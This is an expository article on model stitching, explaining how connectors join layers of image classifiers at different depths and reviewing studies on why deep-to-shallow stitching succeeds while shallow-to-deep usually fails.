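# Model stitching between layers at different depths

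## How model stitching compares layers

Model stitching is a method for comparing the layers of neural networks. An experimenter splits two trained networks, joins the early part of one to the late part of the other through a small trained connector, and measures how well the combined network performs the original task. If it performs well, researchers usually conclude that the two networks hold similar information at the cut. Most early work cut both networks at the same depth. Later experiments, nearly all on small image classifiers, cut them at different depths and found that the output of a late layer in one network can often be fed into an early layer of another with little loss of accuracy, while feeding an early layer's output into a late layer usually fails. Researchers disagree about what this means, and their disagreement bears on the common assumption that separately trained networks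 have corresponding layers.

### Layers, activations and frozen networks

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines them using stored coefficients called weights, and passes a new array to the next layer. The array that a layer outputs for one input is its activation. A network $f$ with $m$ layers is the composition $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ acts on the input $x$ and $f_m$ gives the answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly right. A frozen network can still process inputs, but its weights no longer change.

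The shape of an activation depends on the kind of network. In a convolutional image network, it is a stack of grids called channels, with one number per channel at each grid position. The convolutional networks in most stitching studies are ResNets, whose blocks are grouped into four stages. From one stage to the next, the grid's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles. A transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Stitching studies usually count a whole block as one layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares a ResNet-18, which has eight layers by this count, and a small Vision Transformer, which has twelve. The standard test data is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing scores 10%.

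### Building the stitched network

Take two frozen networks, a sender $f$ and a receiver $g$, and pick layer $i$ in the sender and layer $j$ in the receiver. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the sender's layers up to and including $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after $j$. An image $x$ first passes through $f_{\le i}$. The connector $T$ then converts the resulting activation into an array of the shape that the receiver's layer $j$ normally outputs, and $g_{>j}$ carries that array through to a class label. The whole stitched network is

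$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

This computation skips the receiver's first $j$ layers. On the same image, they would have produced $g_{\le j}(x)$, the activation that the receiver's later layers normally take as input. Only the weights of $T$ change during stitching.

Stitching needs a connector because two networks can learn the same features but store them in different channels. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined image classifiers without one and got an error rate above 99%. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, showed that retraining all the receiver's later layers instead can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one, because the retrained layers learn the task themselves.

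The usual compromise is an affine connector, $T(a) = Ma + b$, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. It can permute, rescale and mix channels, but it has no nonlinear step, so it cannot do much processing of its own. In a convolutional network, the connector is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map from the sender's channels to the receiver's at every grid position. In a transformer, the connector applies the same affine map to every token.

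Sharing the map keeps the connector small. Between two activations of 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, a shared map has 4,160 coefficients, while an unrestricted affine map would have over four billion. Sharing also prevents the connector from moving information from one part of the image to another. Scrambling the grid positions in the sender's activation would therefore lower the stitched network's performance, as Bansal and colleagues point out, but would leave some other similarity scores unchanged.

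The choice of connector family determines which differences between layers the test ignores. A connector restricted to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) ignores fewer differences than a general affine one. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried both, as well as matrices of restricted rank. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses orthogonal connectors, and only between corresponding layers. Bansal and colleagues instead enlarged the 1×1 convolution step by step to 9×9, so that it also used neighbouring positions, and found almost no effect on the stitched network's error when they joined two ResNet-18s at matching layers.

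To check whether a connector is too strong, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained, randomly initialised sender to a trained receiver. They reasoned that a connector able to solve the task by itself would still succeed. Accuracy fell sharply at the later layers but hardly at the earliest ones, which they took to show that early trained layers behave much like random ones.

Layers at different depths in a ResNet may also have grids of different sizes, so the grids have to be resized. Balogh and Jelasity resize each channel by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, before applying the 1×1 convolution. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, enlarge a grid by copying each value into a small square, and shrink one with a convolution over 2×2 or 4×4 patches. Their shrinking connector therefore combines several positions and has more weights than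 the enlarging one, which keeps every value it starts with.

Csiszárik and colleagues questioned enlarging the smaller grid because doing so needs information that grid does not have. In their one check across depths, they used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, and they stitched only from the earlier layer to the later one wherever the grid sizes differed. This left out most deep-to-shallow stitching, which later became the interesting direction.

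### Training and scoring the connector

There are two main ways to choose the connector's weights, $\theta$. Task-loss matching trains the whole stitched network on the original task, with everything but the connector frozen:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for wrong answers, normally cross-entropy. Direct matching ignores the labels and fits the connector's output to the expected activation:

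$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\|T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|\Big].$$

The expected activation $g_{\le j}(x)$ appears only in the second formula. Task-loss matching gives a low loss to any connector output from which the receiver's later layers reach the right label, even if the receiver would never produce that activation. Direct matching counts every discrepancy by its size, including discrepancies in directions that the later layers ignore, so a connector can come numerically close to the expected activation and still greatly reduce accuracy. Much of the dispute about mismatched depths is about which of these errors matters more.

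Direct matching also takes much less computation in practice. With an affine connector, it is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and Balogh and Jelasity solved it with 100 training images. The same map applies at every position, so 100 images on a 16×16 grid provide 25,600 examples for the fit.

Task-loss matching needs gradient descent, which can get stuck. When Csiszárik and colleagues started 50 connectors from random weights and 50 from the least-squares solution, some of the random starts ended with poor accuracy, while the least-squares starts consistently did well. Several later studies also started from the least-squares solution, so their task-loss connectors are direct-matching connectors trained further on the labels. Because training can get stuck, a low score may reflect a bad training run, and the measured score is only a lower bound on what the best connector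 could do.

Csiszárik and colleagues mostly trained the connector to reproduce the receiver's own output probabilities rather than the true labels, and saw no important difference between the two. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found cases where the two differ and treat them as separate methods. They also propose functional latent alignment, which falls between direct matching and task-loss matching. It trains the connector, again without labels, to reproduce the receiver's normal activations at layer $j$ and every later layer through the second-to-last.

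The usual score for a stitched network is its relative accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver classifies 92% of test images correctly and the stitched network 46%, the relative accuracy is 0.5. Bansal and colleagues instead report the difference in error, which they call the stitching penalty. Hernandez and colleagues use raw accuracy, since all their networks score above 90% on their own.

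The score needs a baseline for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a stitched network that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of about 0.11. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Csiszárik and colleagues calculated that always giving the more common answer would score 87.63% on it, so a stitched score of 97% there is much less impressive than it sounds.

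### Depth, direction and the stitching matrix

The layer indices $i$ and $j$ can differ. Positions in networks of different lengths can be compared by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network. Backward stitching goes from a layer into one at a smaller relative depth (deep to shallow), and forward stitching goes into one at a greater relative depth (shallow to deep). Layer 6 of an 8-layer sender has relative depth 0.75, so joining it to layer 8 of a 16-layer receiver, at 0.5, is backward stitching even though 8 is the larger number. Athanasiadis and colleagues use "backward" in an unrelated sense, for whether two networks treat the same sets of inputs as indistinguishable.

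In self-stitching, the sender and the receiver are the same network. If $i = j$, stitching only inserts a connector, which could leave everything unchanged. If $i > j$, some layers run twice, and if $i < j$, some never run. The table below shows this for a network with four layers followed by a final classifier, which every stitched version keeps. Each cell lists the layers that run, with T marking the connector.

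| Sender layer | Receiver layer 1 | Receiver layer 2 | Receiver layer 3 | Receiver layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 T 2 3 4 | 1 T 3 4 | 1 T 4 | 1 T |
| **2** | 1 2 T 2 3 4 | 1 2 T 3 4 | 1 2 T 4 | 1 2 T |
| **3** | 1 2 3 T 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 T 3 4 | 1 2 3 T 4 | 1 2 3 T |
| **4** | 1 2 3 4 T 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 T 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 T 4 | 1 2 3 4 T |

Replacing each list with the accuracy of that stitched network gives a stitching matrix. Cells on the diagonal compare layers at the same depth, cells below it are for backward stitching, and cells above it are for forward stitching. The matrix need not be symmetric, because feeding layer 4 into layer 1 is a different experiment from feeding layer 1 into layer 4. Backward-stitched networks are also longer than forward-stitched ones. The image passes through seven layers in the bottom-left cell's network and one in the top-right cell's.

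Filling in a matrix takes a lot of compute because every cell needs its own connector. Balogh and Jelasity computed 22,880 connectors for a single table of results on two small architectures. Hernandez and colleagues stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets. This partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from small networks on small images.

### The expectation of one counterpart per layer

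Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to test whether networks with entirely different weights capture the same visual information. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with those of three similar networks in turn, cutting both networks after the same convolutional layer. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%. When the cut came after the first layer, every combined network matched that rate. When it came after the fifth, the error rate was 50% if the network supplying the first layers had been trained on the same object photographs as AlexNet, and 65% if it had been trained on photographs of places. They concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

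Bansal and colleagues revived the method and extended it to networks that differed in random starting weights, training data, width or training objective. Their formal definition lets any activation replace the output of the receiver's first layers, but in their experiments they stitched only layers at the same position, which form the diagonal of the matrix. Networks that started from different random weights could be stitched at every layer with little loss of performance, and their conclusions from this became influential. Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently in the same year, also stitched only layers at the same position in their main experiments.

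Separate research on representation similarity encouraged people to assume that the rest of the matrix would look different. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. They found that CKA could match the layers of networks trained from different random starts. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same for five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, where each layer's highest-scoring match in another network was its counterpart.

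Hernandez and colleagues spelled out what this would mean for stitching. They expected each sender layer to have one best match in the receiver, with every other receiver layer scoring lower by some non-negligible margin $\epsilon$, and they expected different sender layers to have different best matches. Between networks of unequal length the diagonal would merely change its slope. The reasoning was that each layer discards some detail of the image, so that distant layers hold different information and should not be interchangeable. For two four-layer networks, the expected matrix of relative accuracies would look something like this (the numbers are made up):

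| Sender layer | Receiver layer 1 | Receiver layer 2 | Receiver layer 3 | Receiver layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| **2** | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| **3** | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| **4** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The same-depth experiments could not confirm this picture, because high scores on the diagonal are just as compatible with high scores everywhere. The random-sender control rules out a connector that can extract the answer from any activation, but not one that can extract it from almost any trained layer, regardless of depth. Distinguishing these possibilities requires scores for the off-diagonal cells, where the stitched layers are at different depths.

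## What happens when layers at different depths are stitched

Most of the evidence about the off-diagonal cells comes from three studies. All three used small image classifiers and trained the connector by task-loss matching, so a high score means only that the receiver's later layers still produced the right label. The studies differ in how much of the matrix they covered.

### An early matrix without most of its backward cells

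Csiszárik and colleagues published the earliest of these matrices in an appendix to their 2021 paper, as a sanity check on the method. They used two ResNet-20s trained on the same CIFAR-10 images in different orders. A ResNet-20 is a narrow network with one convolution followed by nine blocks, in three levels of 16, 32 and 64 channels. On its own, each network classified about 92% of the test images correctly. One heatmap shows relative accuracy, and another shows the cross-entropy between the stitched network's outputs and the receiver's. Csiszárik and colleagues did not comment on the off-diagonal pattern.

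Csiszárik and colleagues' procedure could hardly have produced a surprising result for backward stitching, because it never fed a layer near the end of the network into one near the beginning. The front convolution and the nine blocks make ten positions, and 45 of the 100 ordered pairs run backward. In 33 of those, the sending layer's grid is smaller than the receiving layer's, and the researchers would not enlarge a grid. The other 12 pairs join layers with the same grid size, at most three blocks apart.

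The low values in these heatmaps are also hard to interpret, because Csiszárik and colleagues trained these connectors from random weights, and such training sometimes gets stuck. Even layers at the same depth did not always score near 1. In the main experiments, stitching two ResNet-20s just after the first convolution gave a relative accuracy of 80%.

### The triangle in small ResNets

Hernandez and colleagues built 16 small ResNets by giving each of the four stages either one or two blocks. The shortest, with four blocks, is a ResNet-10, and the longest, with eight, is a ResNet-18. Each network scored above 90% on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of one into every block of the other. The networks have 96 blocks in total, which gives 96², or 9,216, combinations of blocks. They also treated the first convolution as a position.

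Hernandez and colleagues trained each connector for four epochs, or passes through the training images. They reused the training settings that had worked for the small ResNets, without tuning them for the connectors.

Accuracy was high when the sender layer was at the same depth as the receiver layer or deeper, and it dropped when the sender layer was shallower. In a grid with sender layers listed down the side and receiver layers along the top, the high-accuracy cells fill the triangle on and below the diagonal. The researchers had expected high accuracy only on the diagonal. Accuracy inside the triangle was near 90%, so stitching across the full depth of the network lowered accuracy by a few points at most.

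The bottom-left cell shows the extreme case for two ResNet-18s, in which an affine map connects the sender's eighth block to the receiver's first. The image passes through all eight of the sender's blocks, the affine map, and then the receiver's last seven blocks, which had previously only processed the output of an early layer. The stitched network still classifies nearly as well as either original.

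If each block in one eight-block network matched exactly one block in another, eight of the 64 cells would be high. The triangle has 36 high cells. The sender's last block works with all eight receiver blocks, while its first block works only with the receiver's first. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' results, since the diagonal they measured is one edge of the triangle, but it means that a high score on the diagonal does not identify a layer's counterpart.

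The triangle makes the matrix strongly asymmetric, because feeding block 8 into block 1 works but the reverse does not. CKA cannot show this asymmetry because its formula gives the same score in either order.

The evidence that backward stitching works is stronger than the evidence that forward stitching fails, because a stitched score is only a lower bound on what the best connector could achieve. Each connector trained for four epochs, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues allowed up to 30 for training to level off, so more training might have raised some of the low scores.

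A shortage of weights in the connector does not explain why forward stitching failed. With the channel and grid sizes of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, stitching from the first stage to the last means shrinking a 32×32 grid of 64 channels to a 4×4 grid of 512 channels. A single convolution that does this over 8×8 patches has 8 × 8 × 64 × 512 weights, about 2.1 million. In the opposite direction, the connector copies values to enlarge the grid and then applies a 1×1 convolution with 512 × 64 weights, about 33,000. The forward connector does worse even though it has 64 times as many weights.

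### Relative depth and layer number

The networks had different lengths, so Hernandez and colleagues needed a way to say where the triangle's edge falls. If the sender has $I$ layers and the receiver has $J$, they found high accuracy between sender layer $i$ and receiver layer $j$ whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

A pair of layers is inside the triangle if the receiver's layer is at the same relative depth as the sender's layer or a smaller one. For example, when the four-block ResNet-10 is the sender and the eight-block ResNet-18 is the receiver, the sender's block 2 and the receiver's block 4 are both at relative depth 0.5 (2/4 and 4/8), so this pair is inside the triangle. The receiver's block 5 is at 5/8 = 0.625, so pairing it with the sender's block 2 falls outside. The table shows the result for every pair.

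| Sender block (relative depth) | 1 (0.125) | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.375) | 4 (0.5) | 5 (0.625) | 6 (0.75) | 7 (0.875) | 8 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0.25)** | high | high | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| **2 (0.5)** | high | high | high | high | low | low | low | low |
| **3 (0.75)** | high | high | high | high | high | high | low | low |
| **4 (1)** | high | high | high | high | high | high | high | high |

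If the networks swap roles, stitching into a smaller layer number can fail. Block 3 of the ResNet-18 is at relative depth 0.375 and block 2 of the ResNet-10 is at 0.5, so stitching from block 3 into block 2 falls outside the triangle.

Networks with four to eight blocks are a weak test of this rule, and Hernandez and colleagues limited their main conclusion to networks of similar length. In an appendix, they stitched a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-34, which has twice as many blocks (16), in both directions, again on CIFAR-10. The same triangle appeared, and its edge still ran from the top-left cell to the bottom-right, although the matrix was no longer square. The rule becomes $j \le 2i$ with the ResNet-18 as sender and $j \le i/2$ with the ResNet-34 as sender. They called the result perplexing because the stitching procedure doesn't use the length of either network.

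The boundary may follow the stages rather than relative depth, a possibility they did not examine. In a ResNet-18, the four stages end after blocks 2, 4, 6 and 8, and in a ResNet-34 after blocks 3, 7, 13 and 16, so a block's relative depth is a fairly good guide to its stage. A rule of "into the same stage or an earlier one" would produce a very similar triangle. The two rules disagree only near the diagonal. For instance, block 8 of the ResNet-34 and block 5 of the ResNet-18 are both in the third stage, but stitching from the ResNet-34 block to the ResNet-18 block goes from relative depth 0.5 to 0.625.

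The relative-depth rule also describes a pattern in heatmaps. Hernandez and colleagues set no cut-off for a high score and did not count exceptions, so it is safest to assume the rule locates the edge of the triangle only to within a block or two.

### Random networks as a control

To check that overly strong connectors had not produced the triangle, Hernandez and colleagues used a randomly initialised network of each of the 16 architectures as a sender or receiver. On their own, these untrained networks scored about 10%. Bansal and colleagues had tried untrained senders at matching layers, and this control added untrained receivers and mismatched depths.

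Accuracy was low across the matrix, except in a few corner cells. Which corner depended on which network was untrained.

With an untrained sender and a trained receiver, the high scores were in the top-left corner, where both layers are early. Hernandez and colleagues explain that the connector can easily undo a few random layers and give the receiver usable input. This is plausible because the first convolution in a ResNet-18 built for small images typically computes 64 numbers from each patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours, and the patch holds only 27 numbers. Even random filters therefore lose little of the image, and a linear combination of their outputs can come close to what trained filters would have produced. Nearly all of the receiver's trained layers then process the result.

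With a trained sender and an untrained receiver, the high scores were in the bottom-right corner, where both layers are late. Hernandez and colleagues say only that this case is analogous, but for the very last cell the reason is exact. After its final block, a ResNet averages the activation over the grid and applies one linear classifier. Let $a$ be the sender's averaged activation, let $W_f$ and $c_f$ be the weights and constants of the sender's classifier, and let $W_g$ and $c_g$ be those of the receiver's. The stitched network outputs

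$$W_g(Ma + b) + c_g,$$

where $M$ and $b$ are the connector's matrix and constant. With ten classes and 512 channels, $W_g$ is a 10×512 matrix. A random matrix of that shape almost certainly has a right inverse, meaning a matrix $W_g^{+}$ for which $W_g W_g^{+}$ is the identity. If the connector uses $M = W_g^{+}W_f$ and $b = W_g^{+}(c_f - c_g)$, the output becomes $W_f a + c_f$, which is exactly the sender's own answer. The receiver contributes nothing, so it does not matter that it never learned anything.

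The same algebra applies when the receiver has been trained. When a sender layer feeds the receiver's last position, the connector can cancel the receiver's classifier and substitute any linear classifier. The last column of a ResNet's stitching matrix therefore measures how well a linear classifier can predict the class from each sender layer, and it depends little on the receiver. The bottom-right corner of the triangle would be bright for almost any successful sender.

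The control with untrained networks is most useful at the bottom left, where a late layer feeds into an early one. Stitching there fails if either network is untrained, so the connector alone does not explain the high accuracy between trained networks.

That does not yet show that the two layers hold the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found that even clustered random noise could be stitched successfully into networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or ImageNet (photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes). An untrained ResNet is a weaker baseline than clustered noise, because its late activations are not arranged in helpful clusters.

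### Self-stitching and a transformer

Balogh and Jelasity tried fewer architectures but trained ten ResNet-18s and ten ViT-Ti networks, each from a different random start. ViT-Ti is a very small Vision Transformer with twelve blocks and 192 numbers per token. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets averaged 93.57% accuracy and the transformers 88.86%. Every connector had a better starting point, the least-squares solution, and then trained for longer, with 30 epochs on the labels.

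Each network was stitched to itself and to the other networks of its architecture. Ten networks form 45 pairs, so adding the 10 self-stitched cases gave 55 matrices for each architecture. A ResNet-18 matrix has 64 cells and a ViT-Ti matrix has 144, so 11,440 connectors were trained on the task loss in total.

Self-stitching is informative because we know the correct result in advance for the diagonal cells, and only for those. A connector that changes nothing gives a relative accuracy of exactly 1 there, and the least-squares initialization already supplies that connector.

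Balogh and Jelasity found that layers very far apart in the same ResNet-18 could score as high as a layer stitched to itself, and some layers scored higher with another layer than with themselves. Relative accuracy was also mostly excellent between separately trained networks, including for distant layers, although the connector there also has to translate from one set of channels to another.

Which layer ranks first matters less than the number of near-ties between layers that ought to be doing different jobs. Training on the labels can push a stitched network's accuracy slightly past the original's, and when several cells are all close to 1, small differences decide which ranks highest. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a single image is enough to break a tie.

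In an earlier version of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues also examined cross-layer stitching on ResNet-18. They concluded that the high similarity between distant layers is a property of the networks and not an artifact of training on labels, whereas Balogh and Jelasity attribute it to the training.

In the transformer ViT-Ti, layers can be stitched across different depths without a change in shape. In a ResNet, a jump across several blocks usually changes the grid size and channel count, so the connector has a different form in each direction. Every ViT-Ti block outputs 65 tokens of 192 numbers each, one for each of 64 image patches and one extra "class token" that the final classifier reads. The connector therefore has the same form for every pair of layers, with 192 × 192 + 192 = 37,056 coefficients whether it runs backward or forward, and distant layers still scored high.

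Balogh and Jelasity made the same check on a convolutional network. They built a custom ResNet-18 without downsampling, so that all its activations had the same height and width, and stitched it to itself. Distant layers could still be stitched with high accuracy, so this result does not depend on resizing, although resizing may affect individual scores.

Layers are easier to tell apart in the ResNet's matrix than in the transformer's. A layer scored highest with itself in about 64% of the ResNet cases but only 24% of the ViT-Ti cases. Part of this gap is expected, because each transformer layer is compared with eleven others and each ResNet layer with seven. The rest suggests that scores vary less near the transformer's diagonal. Balogh and Jelasity do not describe either matrix as a triangle or test the relative-depth rule, so the clean boundary that Hernandez and colleagues drew is a result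 about ResNets.

Forward stitching in a transformer also faces an obstacle that a ResNet does not have. The connector treats each token separately, so only the transformer's own blocks can move information from the image patches into the class token. If the sender's first block feeds the receiver's last position, the classifier receives only what the class token picked up in a single block. A ResNet's classifier averages over the whole grid, so even an early layer can pass on something from every part of the image. The top-right corner of a transformer's matrix should therefore be low, because the sender has done little processing and most of what it has computed sits in tokens that the classifier does not use.

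### What the experiments have held fixed

Nearly every cross-depth score comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The exception is a single check by Balogh and Jelasity, who stitched ViT-Ti to itself on ImageNet. They could train each connector for only five epochs, but still found high scores between distant layers. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to tiny images. It is much more limited than the CIFAR-10 evidence, however, because it covers one architecture and no pairs of separately trained networks. ViT-Ti is also a weak ImageNet classifier, with an average accuracy of 65.5%, so a stronger network might behave differently.

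Model size has varied even less. The largest network with a published cross-depth matrix in these studies is the ResNet-34, which is small by current standards. Balogh and Jelasity list this as a limitation. They do not know how the problem depends on the complexity of the task or model, and they estimate that finding out would take orders of magnitude more computing than they had. Their experiments had already used more than a year and a half of GPU time.

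Some evidence suggests that stitching gets harder in larger models. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) examines vision foundation models, which are large image networks trained once and reused for many tasks. It reports that plain task-loss training struggled, with some stitched networks doing much worse than either original, especially at shallow positions. The paper joins source and target at the same layer number, so it does not test mismatched depths. The models also differ in what they were trained to do, so size may not be the cause. But if stitching on the diagonal is unreliable in these models, results from the triangle below it may not carry over to them either.

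All three groups stitched image classifiers, and in every cross-depth matrix of trained networks the sender and the receiver had learned the same classification task. Their results do not cover language models, or networks that must produce a detailed output such as a label for every pixel. A network with a richer output has to carry more information to its last layer than a ten-way classifier, which needs very little.

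ResNets and Vision Transformers also both have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so each block adjusts the activation it receives rather than having to build a new one. This could make distant layers easier to interchange. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a plain ten-layer convolutional network without skip connections, but only at matching layers.

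## Three readings of the results

Researchers have offered three explanations for the high scores in backward stitching. The first is that skip connections let the blocks of a residual network keep adjusting one shared set of features, so a block's depth does not fix its role. The second, more sceptical explanation is that a connector trained on labels learns to exploit the receiver. The scores would then be misleading, and the older view that layers correspond could still be right. The third accepts the scores but treats them as specific to the backward direction, because a deep layer keeps what a shallower position needs, while a shallow layer lacks what a deeper position needs.

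### The connector exploits the receiver

Hernandez and colleagues proposed a possible explanation they called the hacking hypothesis, in which the connector's output differs from the expected activation but the receiver's later layers still turn it into the right label. They guessed that the output might be a generic, unrealistic set of the most salient features for a class, or something like an adversarial example, which is an input altered to force a particular answer. They could not confirm this with their numerical checks.

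The sizes involved make the idea plausible. The first block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 outputs 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, or 65,536 numbers, and the receiver's later layers reduce them to ten class scores. Almost any activation can therefore be changed slightly in at least 65,526 independent directions without changing the scores. These changes don't affect the task loss either, so task-loss matching doesn't move the connector back toward the expected activation. However, the connector is one small affine map that has to work for every image and every grid position. Balogh and Jelasity, who defend the hypothesis most fully, admit that it would be somewhat surprising for such a weak map to manage this.

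They base their argument on what layers do. Lenc and Vedaldi had already concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are specific to the task, and other researchers found that a classifier's last layers cluster each class's activations together. If that is right, a measure that rates the first and last blocks as nearly identical is wrong.

They also hold that any sound measure must pass the layer identification test. Within a single network, each layer should score as most similar to itself, which they consider a bare minimum for any definition of similarity. Between two networks of the same architecture, each layer should score as most similar to the layer in the same position, a requirement they adopt from Kornblith and colleagues.

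Task-loss matching often fails both versions of the test, and Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to training on labels. Each of their connectors starts from the direct-matching solution, which always passes the test within a network, so the failure must arise during the label training that follows. They propose that this training produces out-of-distribution activations.

The layer identification test is the premise most open to dispute. It treats similarity as closeness, so each layer should be most similar to itself. Relative accuracy instead measures whether the receiver still works, and many different layers could keep it working. If the goal is only to find which layers can replace which, a tie between a layer and a distant one is not an error. A distant layer scoring higher than the layer itself is harder to excuse, since that gain comes from fitting the connector to the task.

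Discrediting the scores removes evidence against corresponding layers but does not provide evidence for them. That evidence has to come from another measure, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. They still accept low scores from task-loss matching as evidence that two layers are functionally different, so in their view the failures of forward stitching remain informative. They say that one bad case is enough to show that a method is unreliable, but that they do not know how general the problem is.

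### Compatibility runs one way

Hernandez and colleagues' other explanation has two versions. In one, a network keeps most of the fine detail of the image through all its layers, contrary to the usual assumption. In the other, it discards detail layer by layer until only the class information remains, and the connector only has to pass on that information. Both versions predict that backward stitching works on CIFAR-10. Their predictions should differ when the receiver has to produce something more detailed than one of ten labels.

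They suggested that the reverse direction might fail because shrinking a grid loses detail. This could explain the failure in ResNets, but not in a transformer, where nothing is resized.

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues asked whether the asymmetry was just a by-product of training on labels. If it was, a method that never uses labels should remove it, so they tried functional latent alignment. They still attributed the asymmetry to the networks. A connector guided by the receiver's later layers can recover what an early position needs from a deep layer, but this guidance cannot make up for processing that a shallow layer has not yet done.

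They also concluded that training on labels can create false alignment, so they accept part of the hacking hypothesis but deny that it explains the asymmetry. This position depends on functional latent alignment being hard to exploit. It is harder to exploit than task-loss matching, but it allows the connector's output to differ from the expected activation if the later layers then match more closely. If every layer has equal weight and a receiver with eight blocks is stitched at block 1, only an eighth of the loss applies to the stitched layer itself.

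Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give one-way compatibility a formal definition. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's activation, $Z_2$ the receiver's and $Y$ the label. They call the two layers functionally similar for the task if neither holds label information that the other lacks. In symbols, $I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$, which is the information about the label that $Z_2$ would add for someone who already knew $Z_1$, must be zero, and so must the reverse, $I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2)$. Stitching from $Z_1$ into $Z_2$ tests only the first. For a limited family $S$ of connectors and the receiver's frozen later layers $h_2$, they prove that the corresponding quantity is the extra loss from stitching:

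$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, h_2(s(z_1)))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, h_2(z_2))\big]\Big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors that the connectors and $h_2$ make available. The value is zero whenever the stitched network does at least as well as the receiver. A successful backward stitch therefore means that the deep layer can give the receiver all the label information it would get from its own shallow layer. For the two layers to be similar, the forward stitch must also work. Almudévar and Ortega score a pair of layers by the lower of its two relative accuracies, so a pair with 0.97 backward and 0.45 forward would get 0.45.

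Their own example has the opposite asymmetry to the triangle. They expect a layer's input to be easy to stitch into its output, because the layer itself is a perfect connector, and they expect the reverse to fail because layers destroy information. The theory is still compatible with the triangle, because an affine connector cannot reproduce the nonlinear layers that a forward stitch skips, and because the information that layers destroy matters here only if it is relevant to the label. Little of it is in a good classifier.

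However, the definition does not settle the dispute with Balogh and Jelasity. It does not require $s(z_1)$ to resemble anything that $h_2$ normally receives, so a connector that exploits the receiver brings the quantity to zero just as well as one that reproduces the expected activation.

### Layers refine a shared state

The case for a shared state began with residual networks, before anyone had published a stitching matrix across depths. In a residual block, the output is $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$, where $f_i$ is the block's own computation. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded this formula. For two blocks it gives

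$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

In a residual network, the data can go through each block or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths from input to output. Block $i$ receives a mixture from $2^{i-1}$ paths. A plain network such as VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, has only one path, and each layer depends entirely on the one before. Veit and colleagues argued that the paths in a residual network do not depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. This conflicts with the traditional view that layers form a strict hierarchy, each building on the last.

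The ensemble view leaves a question open, which is how a block can cope when its input changes. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, answered that the blocks within a stage all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate, and the rest improve it. If the first block detects simple shapes, the others in its stage also work on simple shapes. Let $a^{(k)}$ be the value of one feature after block $k$, and let $A$ be the value it is converging to. Their condition is that every estimate is right on average over the inputs:

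$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a^{(k)} - A\big] = 0, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[a^{(k)} - a^{(k-1)}\big] = 0.$$

Each block adds zero to the feature on average, and deeper blocks should have smaller errors.

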